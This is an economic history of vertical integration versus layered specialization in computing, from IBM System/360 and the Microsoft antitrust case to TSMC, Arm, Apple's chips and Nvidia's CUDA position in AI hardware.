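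Before 1964, a customer who outgrew one IBM computer often had to rewrite its programs for the next. That year IBM introduced System/360, a family of small and large computers that ran the same programs and worked with the same disk drives and printers. The managers of all IBM's existing computer lines opposed it, but senior management overruled them. System/360 brought in more revenue than any other computer line for more than two decades. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) notes that IBM invested in many of the component technologies at once and set up a management structure to coordinate them. A group of independent companies would have found this hard, because each would have had to trust the others to finish compatible parts on time.

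To make the parts work together, IBM had to fix the rules by which they connected. Other companies could use the same rules to build disk and tape drives that plugged into IBM processors. By the late 1960s Telex and Memorex were selling such equipment for less than IBM charged. Gene Amdahl, one of System/360's main designers, left in 1970 to found his own company, and from 1975 it sold complete processors that ran IBM's software. IBM had paid for the modular design, but part of its option value had gone to competitors. IBM responded by cutting prices and altering some of the connections. It kept control of the system as a whole, and most customers continued to buy most of their equipment from it.

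### IBM puts a price on software

In 1969 IBM began to "unbundle", charging separately for some of what it had included with its machines. The new charges covered most engineering help, customer courses and future programs, according to History of Information's *Unbundling at IBM Gives Rise to the Software and Services Industry*. A task force chose which programs to sell separately and which to keep in the price of the hardware. The details came out on 23 June, which *40th Anniversary of the Independent Software Industry* (2009), a programmer's blog post, treats as the industry's birthday.

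IBM had reason to worry about antitrust law. A 1956 settlement with the government already required it to run its data-processing service as a separate subsidiary. Watts Humphrey, then an IBM manager, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* that the company's lawyers had warned against tying one product to another because they considered it illegal for a monopolist. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969. Applied Data Research, a software company whose executive Martin Goetz had long objected to competing with free programs, sued IBM in April.

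Burton Grad, a former member of the task force, pointed out to Goetz in an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013) that IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., had already announced in December 1968 that the company would unbundle. Neither lawsuit can therefore have prompted the announcement, although the expectation of one could have. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that IBM would probably have unbundled without any legal threat, because computer companies have so often bundled and unbundled their products. That general pattern is weak evidence of what one company would have done in a particular year. The Computer History Museum's *Grad, Burton and Hugh Williams oral history* (1985) is more informative. In it, Grad and Williams, his colleague, remembered that IBM first saw unbundling as a legal necessity and later as a business opportunity.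 The law may have determined when IBM unbundled, while the prospect of selling software gave it a reason to continue.

Independent software companies existed before unbundling. Larry Schoenberg, who founded one, dated the first, Computer Usage Company, to 1956 in another Computer History Museum interview (2013). Unbundling helped these companies because IBM began charging for many new programs. It did not settle every dispute, and their sales in the early 1970s are a poor measure of its effect because there was a recession. IBM still sold both computers and software, but customers could now compare the prices of its programs with those of other companies, so specialists could compete in software without having to build a computer. The government pursued its own case until 1982, when it dropped the case without obtaining a remedy.

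### The IBM PC and its copies

The first personal computers sold mainly to hobbyists and gamers, and IBM paid little attention. That changed in the late 1970s, when office workers began buying Apple II computers to run VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program. The industry was already layered. Intel and Motorola sold processors, and an independent company sold CP/M, the most important operating system. IBM wanted its own design to become the standard for offices, so it had to start selling a personal computer before another design became established.

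Developing a personal computer under IBM's usual procedures could have taken two or three years. Frank Cary, the chief executive, gave a group in Boca Raton, Florida, less than one year and let it ignore most company rules. Senior managers could still object to the group's decisions, but they had to travel to headquarters immediately to explain why. None did so in the following year.

The group bought nearly everything from outside. It chose Intel's cheaper 8088 processor over the better 8086 because the 8088 worked with existing parts, and it made IBM's own component divisions compete with other suppliers. The owner of the CP/M operating system feared that IBM would learn its secrets, so IBM turned to Microsoft, a company of 32 people, which bought a system modeled on CP/M from another firm. The main part that IBM designed itself was the BIOS, a small built-in program through which the operating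 system controls the hardware. IBM also published technical details so that others could make software and accessories, and it sold the machine through the retailers Sears and Computerland.

The PC went on sale in August 1981. The group had officially forecast sales of just over 200,000, a figure it kept low to avoid alarming colleagues, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion and would have been the third-largest computer maker in the world as a separate company.

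A competitor could buy the same processor from Intel and almost the same operating system from Microsoft, which had kept the right to sell it to others. Only the BIOS belonged to IBM, and copyright protected its code but not its function. Engineers at Compaq, a new PC maker, wrote a program that did the same job without copying IBM's, and in 1983 the company began selling a portable computer that ran IBM PC software. Phoenix Technologies soon sold a compatible BIOS to other manufacturers. Every program or accessory that an outside company made for the IBM PC now also made these compatible computers, known as clones, more useful.

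Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson argue that IBM could not have entered the PC market in time without buying parts. They think it could still have kept a profitable lead in the design of the machine, much as Intel kept its lead in processors despite competition from copies. Many observers later concluded instead that IBM had made its mistake at the start, by leaving the processor and the operating system to other companies.

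### How IBM lost control

Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM made its decisive error between 1983 and 1985, when it ended the PC division's independence. The division had begun to cause trouble for the rest of the company. A cheap home model, the PCjr, failed publicly in 1984, partly because of a poor keyboard. Faulty hard drives from a single outside supplier later damaged the reputation of another model, the PC/AT. A small company could have treated such failures as ordinary risks, but IBM's mainframe customers were paying for reliability and saw the same name on its PCs. There was also a dispute over commissions, because IBM's salespeople earned none when Sears sold a PC to one of their customers.

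Economists call this problem a diseconomy of scope, meaning that running two businesses together costs more than running them apart. It arises when the businesses have to share something that suits only one of them. IBM could have built a separate factory for PCs, but its PC and mainframe businesses had to share one reputation. The PC business needed to release cheap products quickly and make them work with other companies' products, while the mainframe business needed cautious upgrades that worked with IBM's own. In January 1985 IBM's central distribution division took control of PC sales through retailers, and PC products began to go through the company's usual rounds of consultation.

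IBM's PCs then became dependable but late and expensive. In 1986 Compaq sold the first PC with Intel's new 80386 processor. IBM tried to recover the lead in 1987 with the PS/2, which used IBM's own new internal connection system, Micro Channel. Micro Channel would have helped PCs get data from mainframes, which pleased the mainframe division but met a need that few PC users yet had. It also did not work with the expansion cards that customers already owned. At the same time, IBM stopped selling the PC/AT, its best-selling model, in the United States. In 1988 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and other manufacturers agreed on an alternative that worked with the old cards, and the market no longer followed IBM's designs.

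The second part of the plan was OS/2, an operating system that IBM and Microsoft developed together. Microsoft was also developing Windows, and after Windows 3.0 succeeded in 1990, the partnership ended and IBM continued alone. According to the *Court's Findings of Fact* from the later case against Microsoft in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, IBM spent tens of millions of dollars persuading software companies to support OS/2 Warp, the 1994 version, and tried to make the system run Windows programs. At its peak, OS/2 had about 2,500 applications and 10% of the market for operating systems on PCs with Intel-compatible processors. IBM stopped seeking new applications for it in 1996.

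By then IBM's PC business depended on Windows. In 1995 IBM calculated that the business would lose between 70% and 90% of its sales volume if its machines did not include Windows 95. Microsoft was also IBM's competitor, and it charged IBM more for Windows than it charged Compaq.

The reputation argument explains why a capable company made decisions that look foolish in hindsight, but it is hard to test because nobody knows how an independent PC division would have fared against Compaq. Langlois instead thought that IBM's managers had applied ideas from the mainframe business that did not fit PCs. Either explanation identifies a disadvantage of integration that the theories of markups and hold-up leave out. A company can own two layers, coordinate them well, and still lose because customers in one layer do not want what the coordination produces.

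### The layered industry of 1995

Andrew Grove, Intel's chief executive, popularized the contrast between the two structures in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*. He drew the computer industry of about 1980 as a row of vertical columns. Each column was a company, such as IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation, Sperry Univac or Wang, that supplied its own chips, computers, operating system, applications and sales force. According to Tech Book of the Month's summary of the argument, customers stayed with one company for years to avoid learning another's system. Grove drew the industry of about 1995 as horizontal bars, one for each layer, with several companies competing in each.

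Grove attributed the change to the microprocessor, which put the main part of a computer on one chip that anyone could buy. He estimated that computing became about ten times as cost-effective as a result. Because he ran the leading company in one of the layers, he had an obvious interest in presenting the layered structure as natural. His picture of 1980 is also too simple, since independent companies were already selling software and disk drives for IBM mainframes.

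The more serious omission is that horizontal bars do not show how much competition there is within each layer. The table adds it.

| Layer | Main suppliers in about 1995 | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Intel, with smaller makers of compatible chips | Intel chips in about 80% of PCs |
| Assembled computers | Compaq, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Packard Bell | Intense |
| Operating systems | Microsoft; also IBM and Apple | Microsoft had over 90% of Intel-compatible PCs |
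| Applications | Microsoft and many independent companies | Varied by type of program |
| Sales | Shops, dealers, mail order | Many sellers |

Companies with market power earned higher profits. Analysts expected Intel to earn $3.6 billion in 1995 on sales of about $16 billion, more than 22 cents per dollar of sales, according to Fortune's *Why Andy Grove Can't Stop* (1995). PC makers sold machines that ran the same programs on similar processors, so they had to compete largely on price. This fits Christensen and Raynor's claim that profit moves away from companies that assemble standard parts.

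An executive told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that, as a general rule, new industries start vertical because somebody has to put together the whole service, and become horizontal when they are large enough. This is close to Stigler's theory. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) studied thirty years of the computer industry and offered a more specific explanation. They argued that the real competitors were platforms rather than companies. A platform is a set of standards that buyers and makers of compatible products gather around, such as System/360 or the IBM PC.

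Established platforms are hard to challenge directly because customers who switch would have to replace their programs and retrain their staff. New platforms therefore tend to start with customers the established ones do not serve. Digital sold small computers to engineers before it competed for IBM's corporate customers, and the PC began with hobbyists. Bresnahan and Greenstein called this indirect entry. By the time the two platforms compete, the newcomer already has its own users and software.

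Bresnahan and Greenstein also described the PC as having "divided technical leadership", because different companies led in different components. No company could direct the whole platform as IBM had directed System/360. A leader in one component could also threaten the leader in another, since both already dealt with the same customers. Microsoft, for example, came to influence the PC more than IBM did while IBM was still selling the machine that had given the platform its name. They concluded that the industry had far more technological competition than before. Such competition can exist even when one company monopolises a layer, but that company has a strong reason to watch companies in neighbouring layers.

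### United States v. Microsoft

In May 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft under antitrust law. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that Microsoft had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the previous decade, and at least 95% most recently. Its share would still have been above 80% if Apple's computers had been included.

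The supply of applications protected this share. People wanted an operating system with many programs, and programmers wanted to write for one with many users. Windows had more than 70,000 applications when Apple's system had about 12,000. A new operating system could not catch up just by being better, and paying enough software companies to support it would have cost more than the system was likely to earn.

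The court had some direct evidence about prices. In a 1997 study, Microsoft considered charging $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but found that $89 would bring in the most revenue. It chose $89, and it set the price of Windows 98 without considering what other operating systems cost. The court could not determine whether Microsoft was charging the full monopoly price, but it found that an operating system made up only a small part of the price of a PC, so even a large markup on Windows would have raised the final price only slightly. Double marginalization was possible because Intel and Microsoft each had market power over a part of the same product, but at these prices it probably did less harm than the obstacle to new operating systems.

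Software that ran on top of Windows threatened to weaken that obstacle. An operating system provides ready-made functions, such as drawing a box on the screen, which applications can use instead of including their own instructions for the task. Different systems provide different functions, so a programmer usually has to adapt a Windows application before it will run on an Apple computer. Netscape's web browser, Navigator, provided some functions of its own and ran on more than fifteen operating systems. Sun Microsystems designed its Java programming language so that applications written in it could run on any computer with the right supporting software, which Netscape distributed with Navigator.

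If programmers relied only on Navigator and Java, their applications would run almost anywhere and users could choose an operating system on quality and price. Netscape could reach that point without replacing Windows, because people installed Navigator alongside it. In a May 1995 memorandum, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system". However, the court found that neither Navigator nor Java yet offered enough functions to support a full word processor or spreadsheet.

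Microsoft responded by developing and giving away its own browser, Internet Explorer, which was not in itself unlawful. The case was mainly about how Microsoft kept Navigator off new computers. Its contracts prohibited PC makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon, changing what appeared when a customer first switched on the machine, or otherwise rearranging the screen. PC makers could still add Navigator, but having two browsers confused new users, who then called for help at the manufacturer's expense. Many manufacturers therefore supplied only Internet Explorer, which they could not remove. Hewlett-Packard told Microsoft in 1997 that it would choose a different supplier if it had an alternative.

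In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that Microsoft had used unlawful means to preserve its monopoly. Microsoft had argued that Navigator and Java could not be both too weak to count as competitors and strong enough for it to harm unlawfully, but the court held that the law also protects threats that have not yet matured. The unlawful means included most of Microsoft's restrictions on PC makers, exclusive agreements with internet providers, mixing its browser's code into Windows, misleading Java programmers and pressing Intel to stop supporting Java. Intel was the dominant company in its own layer, so this pressure shows that companies leading different layers can still be far from independent. The court did allow Microsoft to make its own version of Java, though it was incompatible with Sun's, because Microsoft's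 version ran faster.

In June 2000 Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into one company for operating systems and another for applications. The appeals court cancelled the order a year later, in part because it had overturned his finding that Microsoft tried to monopolize browsers and had sent back to the lower court the question of whether bundling the browser with Windows was illegal. It also cancelled the order because Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy and had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. The government then stopped seeking a break-up and in November 2001 agreed to a settlement that restricted Microsoft's conduct.

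The proposed split of Microsoft would have separated operating systems from applications without adding a competitor in either layer. The operating-systems company would have started with the same 95% share. The plan's best chance of increasing competition was that the applications company would no longer have had a reason to protect Windows and could have earned money by supporting other systems. It is uncertain whether that would have been enough, especially since, as the appeals court observed, more than six years had already passed since the first disputed conduct, a very long time in computing.

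Microsoft won the browser market but gained little from the businesses that grew up on the web, such as search and online shopping, which went mainly to other companies. Bresnahan and colleagues see the same conflict here as at IBM. Microsoft had built a browser group of more than 4,000 people, but the managers of Windows did not want it to promote open standards that would make Windows less important, and the company eventually returned the group to its existing organization. The two cases suggest that defending one layer may prevent a company from doing its best in the next, but they were chosen for their fame and cannot establish how often this happens to dominant companies.

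### Similarities and differences with AI

Nvidia's position in AI chips resembles Microsoft's in operating systems. It has a very large share of one layer, and programmers have written a great deal of software for CUDA that would need work to run on other companies' chips. A tool that lets the same model run on several companies' chips could weaken Nvidia, as Navigator and Java threatened to weaken Windows. AI companies also buy from their competitors, as IBM did. Anthropic buys from Google, but it uses several companies' chips, so it depends less on any one supplier than IBM did on Microsoft.

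The model layer has no barrier to competition as strong as the one that protected Windows. An application company can often switch to a different model after some testing and rewriting of instructions, which is much less work than adapting a large program to a new operating system. Serving more users is also more expensive for a model developer than it was for Microsoft. An extra copy of Windows or Internet Explorer cost almost nothing, while every answer from a model uses time on an expensive chip. A model developer that gives its service away to win users therefore loses more money as its users increase.

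The buyers also differ. No PC maker could replace Windows, and IBM failed when it tried. Several of Nvidia's largest customers can afford to design accelerators, and they can run their own models on those chips without waiting for thousands of outside companies to adapt their products. IBM could also build a successful PC from cheap standard parts because an ordinary processor was already good enough for a spreadsheet, whereas many AI customers still pay extra for a more capable model.

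## Lisp machines, contract chip factories and smartphones, 1980 to 2020

In 1980, about twenty people, several of them from the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded Symbolics to sell Lisp machines, which were computers for writing AI programs. Symbolics made almost every part of its computers itself, whereas the personal computer that IBM began planning that year used other companies' parts. Symbolics's sales collapsed before the end of the decade, but in the 2010s Apple earned most of the phone industry's profits with a product whose processor and operating system it designed together. By then chip companies had separated design from manufacture, so Apple could have its own processor without building a factory.

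### Computers for a single language

Lisp is a programming language that AI researchers have used since the late 1950s. Its programs store knowledge in lists, which can grow while the program runs and can contain numbers, text or other lists. In the 1980s companies used Lisp to write expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to tasks such as approving credit.

*Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 student history by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, explains why ordinary computers ran Lisp badly. On the PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, each link in a list held two 18-bit addresses. An 18-bit address can distinguish only 262,144 places in memory, and large expert systems needed many more. Lisp also has to check what kind of item it is handling. Before adding two items, for instance, it must check that both are numbers, which took extra instructions on an ordinary processor.

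Lisp machines did this work in hardware. In the first design, four bits of every 32-bit word were a tag giving the type of the other 28, and the processor could check the tags while it did the addition. The processor also had special instructions for garbage collection, which finds and frees memory that a program no longer needs, and held common Lisp functions in microcode, a store of low-level instructions inside the processor. A short factorial function took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, but 10 instructions and 160 bits on MIT's prototype.

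The operating system and programming tools were also written in Lisp, so a programmer could stop a running program, change it and let it continue. Russell Noftsker, the chief executive of Symbolics, thought this made programmers ten times as productive as on other computers, but his company sold the machines.

Symbolics designed its own processors, circuit boards, operating system, email program and applications, and ran its own factory. Weinreb, one of the founders, recalled in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that every computer company of the time developed its own hardware and software. But Symbolics went on to make monitors and laser printers too, because its engineers disliked the ones they could buy. David Moon, another founder, later regretted the time they had spent on early versions of products that other companies soon made better and more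 cheaply. One main line of computers came out about a year late, and the next about two years late.

Richard Greenblatt founded the other company to come out of the MIT laboratory, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Texas Instruments and Xerox entered the business later. In 1986 the market was worth about $200 million a year, of which Symbolics had 58% and LMI 13%.

### How ordinary workstations caught up

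Sun Microsystems and Apollo sold workstations, powerful computers for one user, with processors from companies such as Motorola. These processors had no special hardware for Lisp, so programmers used other methods, such as storing the tag in the last two bits of an ordinary word. If the computer stores every whole number as four times its value, the last two bits are always 00, and adding two such numbers with the normal instruction gives a correct result that also ends in 00. A compiler could omit the type check where it had already determined the type. In 1987 Sun introduced a processor with an instruction that checked these two bits during an addition, which gave it a small part of the Lisp machine's hardware at very little cost.

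According to Weinreb, Lisp on these workstations was not quite as good as on a Symbolics machine, but it was good enough for most purposes. The workstations were also much cheaper. By 1988 the main Symbolics line cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun workstation that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000.

Much of the difference came from volume. Moon remembered when selling 3,000 machines a year was a big success, so the cost of designing a processor was spread over very few machines. Motorola and Intel sold processors to many computer makers and could afford to design new ones often. Symbolics had to pay for each new generation from the sales of one small product line. Unlike Google when it designed its TPU, Symbolics also had no large business of its own that needed the machines.

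The figures that Graylin and colleagues give for the company's revenue, in millions of dollars, show how quickly sales of machines fell:

| Fiscal year | Products | Training, consulting and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Symbolics lost more than $25 million in fiscal 1987, according to an engineering newspaper article that Horton (1988) reposted on an online forum. By then, many customers wanted only its software but could not buy it without the expensive machine. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 and Symbolics in January 1993.

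Demand for AI was falling at the same time, which makes it harder to tell how much damage the workstations did. Expert systems had disappointed many buyers, and the American military's research agency, DARPA, had cut its funding. Graylin and colleagues emphasise the end of spending on the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Weinreb doubts this programme paid for many Lisp machines, though he agrees DARPA's money mattered.

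Some AI companies had begun to leave Lisp before demand collapsed, so the collapse cannot be the whole explanation. Teknowledge, which sold tools for building expert systems, announced at the end of 1985, while Symbolics was still growing, that it would work in the more common language C. Business customers wanted AI programs that ran on computers they already owned and worked with their other software. Weinreb could name only one outside company, the design-software maker ICAD, that built an application solely for Symbolics machines.

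In 1988 Texas Instruments put a Lisp chip on a board inside an Apple Macintosh and sold the combination for $15,000 to $25,000. It ran Lisp faster than workstations at similar prices, yet Texas Instruments gave up its Lisp computers three years later. Faster Lisp was not worth much to customers who needed many other programs. Those programs increasingly ran on Unix, an operating system that several workstation makers shared, so no single company had to supply them all.

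Christensen's claim fits this case well, since customers accepted slower Lisp in return for a lower price and compatible software. But the claim would have been hard to use as a forecast, because nobody had a measure of how fast Lisp needed to be. The volume argument required only an estimate of how many Lisp machines customers would buy, and by 1988 the total was still only about 7,000.

### Design rules that any factory could use

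In the 1970s, chip designers usually worked for companies that owned chip factories. Each factory had its own rules about how narrow a wire could be and how close two wires could lie, and these rules often ran to 40 pages. In *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (2012), Lynn Conway, then a researcher at Xerox, describes how she and Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, replaced them with two pages of rules.

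In 1977 Conway restated the rules, which had been in microns, as multiples of one length, λ (lambda), which depended on how finely a factory could print. For example, a wire had to be at least 2λ wide in one layer of the chip and 3λ in another. At a factory where λ was 3 microns, these widths were 6 and 9 microns. If λ later fell to 2.5 microns, the same drawing produced wires of 5 and 7.5 microns, and the chip took up about 31% less area.

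The rules had to suit many factories, so they left wider gaps than any one factory required and wasted some space. Conway thought designers would gain more by finishing early and moving to the next, finer process than by squeezing a design into the smallest possible area. The wasted space was a drawback of using a standard interface, which Baldwin and Clark later weighed against the value of changing parts separately.

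Conway tried the method in a course at MIT in 1978. On 6 December, she sent 19 student projects to California over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Hewlett-Packard made the chips, which were on their way back to MIT by 18 January. One student had designed a complete Lisp processor, which failed only because of three wiring errors. The next year, students and researchers at twelve universities sent in designs by 4 December, and their chips were on the way by 2 January. Mead called a factory that made outsiders' designs a "foundry". These small projects showed that outsiders could design working chips, but not that a foundry could find enough paying customers.

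### TSMC and Arm

Morris Chang spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before moving to Taiwan in 1985 to run a government-backed research institute. Within weeks, a minister asked him to plan a semiconductor company and gave him a few days to do it. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he recalled deciding that Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, marketing or patents, but might become good at manufacturing. Its manufacturing technology was two and a half generations behind the leaders by 1987. He had read Mead's work and concluded that a company that only manufactured chips would avoid most of Taiwan's weaknesses.

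Such a company had no obvious market. Intel and Texas Instruments would send it work only when their own factories were full, and would take the work back as soon as they had room. There were hardly any "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory. But Chang had met many designers who wanted to start companies and could not raise the money for a factory. He hoped that a foundry would let them start those companies and become its customers.

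TSMC opened in 1987 with money from the government and from the Dutch company Philips, the only large outside investor willing to take part. It relied mainly on leftover work until about 1991 and lost money in 1987 and 1990. The number of fabless companies then grew quickly. Chang thought there had been fewer than a hundred before 1991 and about a thousand by 2007. A speaker in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007) put their revenue at $50 billion a year. TSMC faced the coordination problem that de Fontenay and Hogendorn described, in which specialists and their customers wait for each other, and patient investors paid for the specialist to start first.

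Fabless companies had previously bought spare capacity from Japanese chipmakers, which also sold their own chips. Hutcheson (2017) stresses TSMC's strict principle of never competing with its customers. A designer has to show its plans to a foundry and depends on that foundry for everything it sells. A foundry with no products of its own has less reason to favour itself when capacity is short. Singapore soon set up a foundry on the same model, according to material reprinted by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. Chang cited an analyst's calculation from about 2005 that TSMC had earned 110% of the combined profit of such foundries, meaning that the others had lost money overall.

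Arm, a British company, split the work further by selling processor designs but not chips. It began inside Acorn, a computer maker. Apple wanted to use Acorn's processor in a handheld computer, the Newton, but did not want to depend on a competitor, according to Physics World. So in 1990 the two companies set up Arm as a joint venture with the chipmaker VLSI Technology. Hermann Hauser, Acorn's co-founder, said in Business Weekly's *40 years of the ARM chip* that Apple paid $1.5 million for 43% of Arm and later sold its stake for $800 million.

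After the Newton failed, Arm's chief executive, Robin Saxby, decided that the company could not depend on single products. He licensed the designs to many chipmakers for an initial fee and a royalty on each chip, usually a few per cent of its price. The business needed very large volumes, because a 2% royalty on a $10 chip brings in 20 cents. At that rate, earning $20 million a year would require 100 million chips. Mobile phones provided the volume, and Arm now says its share of smartphones is above 99%.

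The fixed fee and low royalty also avoid most of the loss from double marginalization. Like TSMC, Arm benefited from not competing with its customers, at least until it introduced its own data-centre processor in March 2026.

### AMD sells its factories and Intel keeps them

The processor maker AMD gave up its chip factories, although its founder, Jerry Sanders, used to say "Real men have fabs" (Los Angeles Times, *AMD swallows its pride and spins off chip-making plants*, 2008). By then a new factory for the most advanced chips cost more than $3 billion, and a newer process would overtake it in about two years, according to AnandTech. Recovering the whole cost in that time would take $1.5 billion a year, which was about a quarter of AMD's 2008 revenue but only 4% of Intel's. This calculation exaggerates the burden, because older factories keep earning money, but it shows why the smaller company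 felt the strain first.

In October 2008 AMD and an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi agreed to form a new company, later called GlobalFoundries, to take over AMD's factories. The fund would invest $2.1 billion, with $1.4 billion going to the new company and the rest to AMD, according to the announcement published by Zawya (2008). When the deal closed in March 2009, GlobalFoundries also took over about $1.1 billion of AMD's debt, Computer Graphics World (2009) reported.

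After the sale, AMD was still bound by a promise to keep buying chips from its former factories. In 2012 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $425 million, partly for permission to have some chips made elsewhere. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018, and AMD moved its best processors to TSMC. By mid-2019 AMD was selling desktop processors made with TSMC's newest process, while most of Intel's used one from 2014.

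Intel had good reasons to stay integrated. Its engineers could adjust a processor and the manufacturing process to each other, and PC sales filled its factories. This worked very well for many years. Intel began selling processors with a new three-dimensional transistor in 2012, about three years before TSMC produced anything similar in volume. But Intel's next important process, originally due in 2016, did not reach high volume until 2019. TSMC had a comparable one in 2018.

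Factory costs had risen. Tech Design Forum's *The player* put the cost of one TSMC factory at around NT$300 billion, or more than $9 billion at the exchange rates of about 2010. TSMC could spread this cost over orders from Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia and many others, while Intel's factories worked almost entirely for Intel. Intel had also missed the largest new source of volume. Paul Otellini, its former chief executive, told The Atlantic in 2013 that he had declined to make the first iPhone's processor because Apple's price was below Intel's expected cost. The cost estimate proved too high, and sales were about a hundred times what anyone had forecast.

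In 2021 Intel announced a plan to make chips for other companies and to buy more of its own chips from TSMC. Its manufacturing division lost about $7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion in 2024. Intel's delays also had technical causes, including an attempt to shrink the circuits unusually far in one step, and a foundry could have made the same mistake. But AMD could change manufacturers when GlobalFoundries fell behind, while Intel's designers had to wait for Intel's factories.

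Specialization alone was not enough. GlobalFoundries, a specialist, stopped trying to make the most advanced chips, while Samsung, which also sold phones and memory chips, continued. Scale fits these results better, as Stigler's theory would suggest. The design rules mattered because they let many customers share one factory, which could then grow to a size that few companies could fill alone.

Christensen's claim that specialists can take over once buyers have more performance than they need fits this case poorly. TSMC overtook Intel in the most advanced chips, whose buyers were still paying for every improvement. Design and manufacture separated because engineers had found a workable interface and because factories had become so expensive. The separation was still incomplete, since TSMC and its largest customers adjust new processes and chip designs to each other, much as Intel's departments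 do, but under contract.

### Apple's phones and Android's

The first iPhone, in 2007, ran Apple's operating system on a processor that Samsung made using an Arm design. In 2008 Apple bought P.A. Semi, a chip-design company with about 150 employees, for $278 million. Two years later it introduced the A4, a chip that combined Arm's processor design with other parts, and from 2012 its chips had a processor core that Apple designed itself. Apple had brought chip design in-house, but it still licensed Arm's instruction set and bought manufacturing from other companies, including TSMC, which began making Apple's phone chips in 2014.

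Google, by contrast, let phone makers use Android, an operating system that first appeared on a phone in 2008, for free. Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi and many smaller companies built the phones, mostly with processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, and by 2018 Google counted more than 24,000 models from over 1,300 brands. Google earned its money from advertising and its app store. Makers that wanted the store also had to install Google's search and browser, a condition for which the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018. The Android industry was therefore layered, with contracts that tied the phone makers closely to Google.

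Android phones made up roughly 85% of the smartphones sold in the late 2010s, but Apple earned most of the profit. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that in the third quarter of 2019 Apple had 32% of handset revenue and 66% of the profit, although it sold only about one smartphone in eight. Samsung, which sold about one in five, had 17% of the profit. Most other Android makers sold similar phones with the same operating system and similar chips, and competed on price as PC makers had.

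These estimates cover only phone makers, so they leave out Google's profits from Android. Including those profits would narrow the gap but not close it. A lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google, told a court in 2016 that Android had brought Google $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit since its launch. Apple earned more than twice that much profit in 2015 alone, mostly from the iPhone.

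Once Apple designed its own processors, it no longer paid a chip company's markup. It could also afford a larger, more expensive chip because it recovered the cost from the price of the phone, whereas Qualcomm had to sell chips that suited many phone makers and earn a profit on each. Apple sold around 200 million iPhones a year, so a $500 million design would have cost about $2.50 per phone.

Integration also helped Apple introduce some features earlier. In 2013 it released the first smartphone with a 64-bit processor, which can handle larger pieces of data at once, and had an operating system ready to use it. Android phones followed about a year later. The phone also had a fingerprint reader connected to a protected area of the processor, which stored the fingerprint data. This required changes to the sensor, the chip and the operating system together. Apple controlled all three, so it did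 not have to wait for other companies to agree on an interface. Some Android makers built their own versions, but Android had no standard way for applications to use a fingerprint reader until 2015.

It is hard to say how much of Apple's profit came from its chips. The iPhone was already very profitable before 2010, and customers also paid for its brand, its applications and the trouble of switching to another system. Samsung designed phones, made many of their components and developed its own processor cores for several years, but it closed the core project in 2019 and returned to Arm's designs. It did not control Android, and it used Qualcomm's chips in many of its phones, so it could gain less than Apple from a processor of its own. Integration helped a company that already had a product people wanted, but it did not save BlackBerry or Nokia, which had controlled both their phones and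 their operating systems and still lost nearly all their customers.

In a 2013 interview with Wired, Christensen pointed to the growth of Android and worried that modular products would do to Apple what they had done to integrated computer makers. He was right about most buyers, who chose cheaper phones that did what they needed. But a large minority kept paying for better cameras, faster processors and longer battery life. A phone's battery and its small, fanless case also limit how much power its processor can use, so more efficient processors remained valuable long after ordinary tasks had become fast.

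Apple sold enough devices to afford designing its own chips, and the effort was worthwhile because of those physical limits and the lack of settled interfaces. In November 2020 Apple extended this approach to its laptops, replacing Intel's processors with a chip based on its phone designs. The new MacBook Air had no fan, and Apple rated its battery for 18 hours of video, up from 12 for the Intel model.

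## Chips and the software that programs them, 2006 to 2026

When Apple replaced Intel's processors in its laptops, it also supplied the operating system and a program that translated old applications. A company that wants to replace Nvidia's GPUs has less control, because Nvidia wrote much of the software that the company's models depend on. Such software can matter more than the chip. Shan, Nishball and Xie report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026) that in early 2026, less than a month of software fixes made GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, up to 18 times faster at answering each user of one large model.

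### One matrix multiplication

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. To multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, a computer calculates each number in the result by multiplying a row of the first and a column of the second pair by pair and adding up the products. In PyTorch, a programmer writes the whole operation as `A @ B`.

Multiplying two matrices that each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 69 billion multiplications and as many additions. Nvidia's B200 chip can do at most 2,250 trillion of these operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 61 microseconds.

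Fetching the numbers could take much longer. If each number takes up two bytes and the chip reads two numbers from its main memory for every multiplication, it has to move 275 billion bytes. The B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second, so this would take 34 milliseconds, and the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

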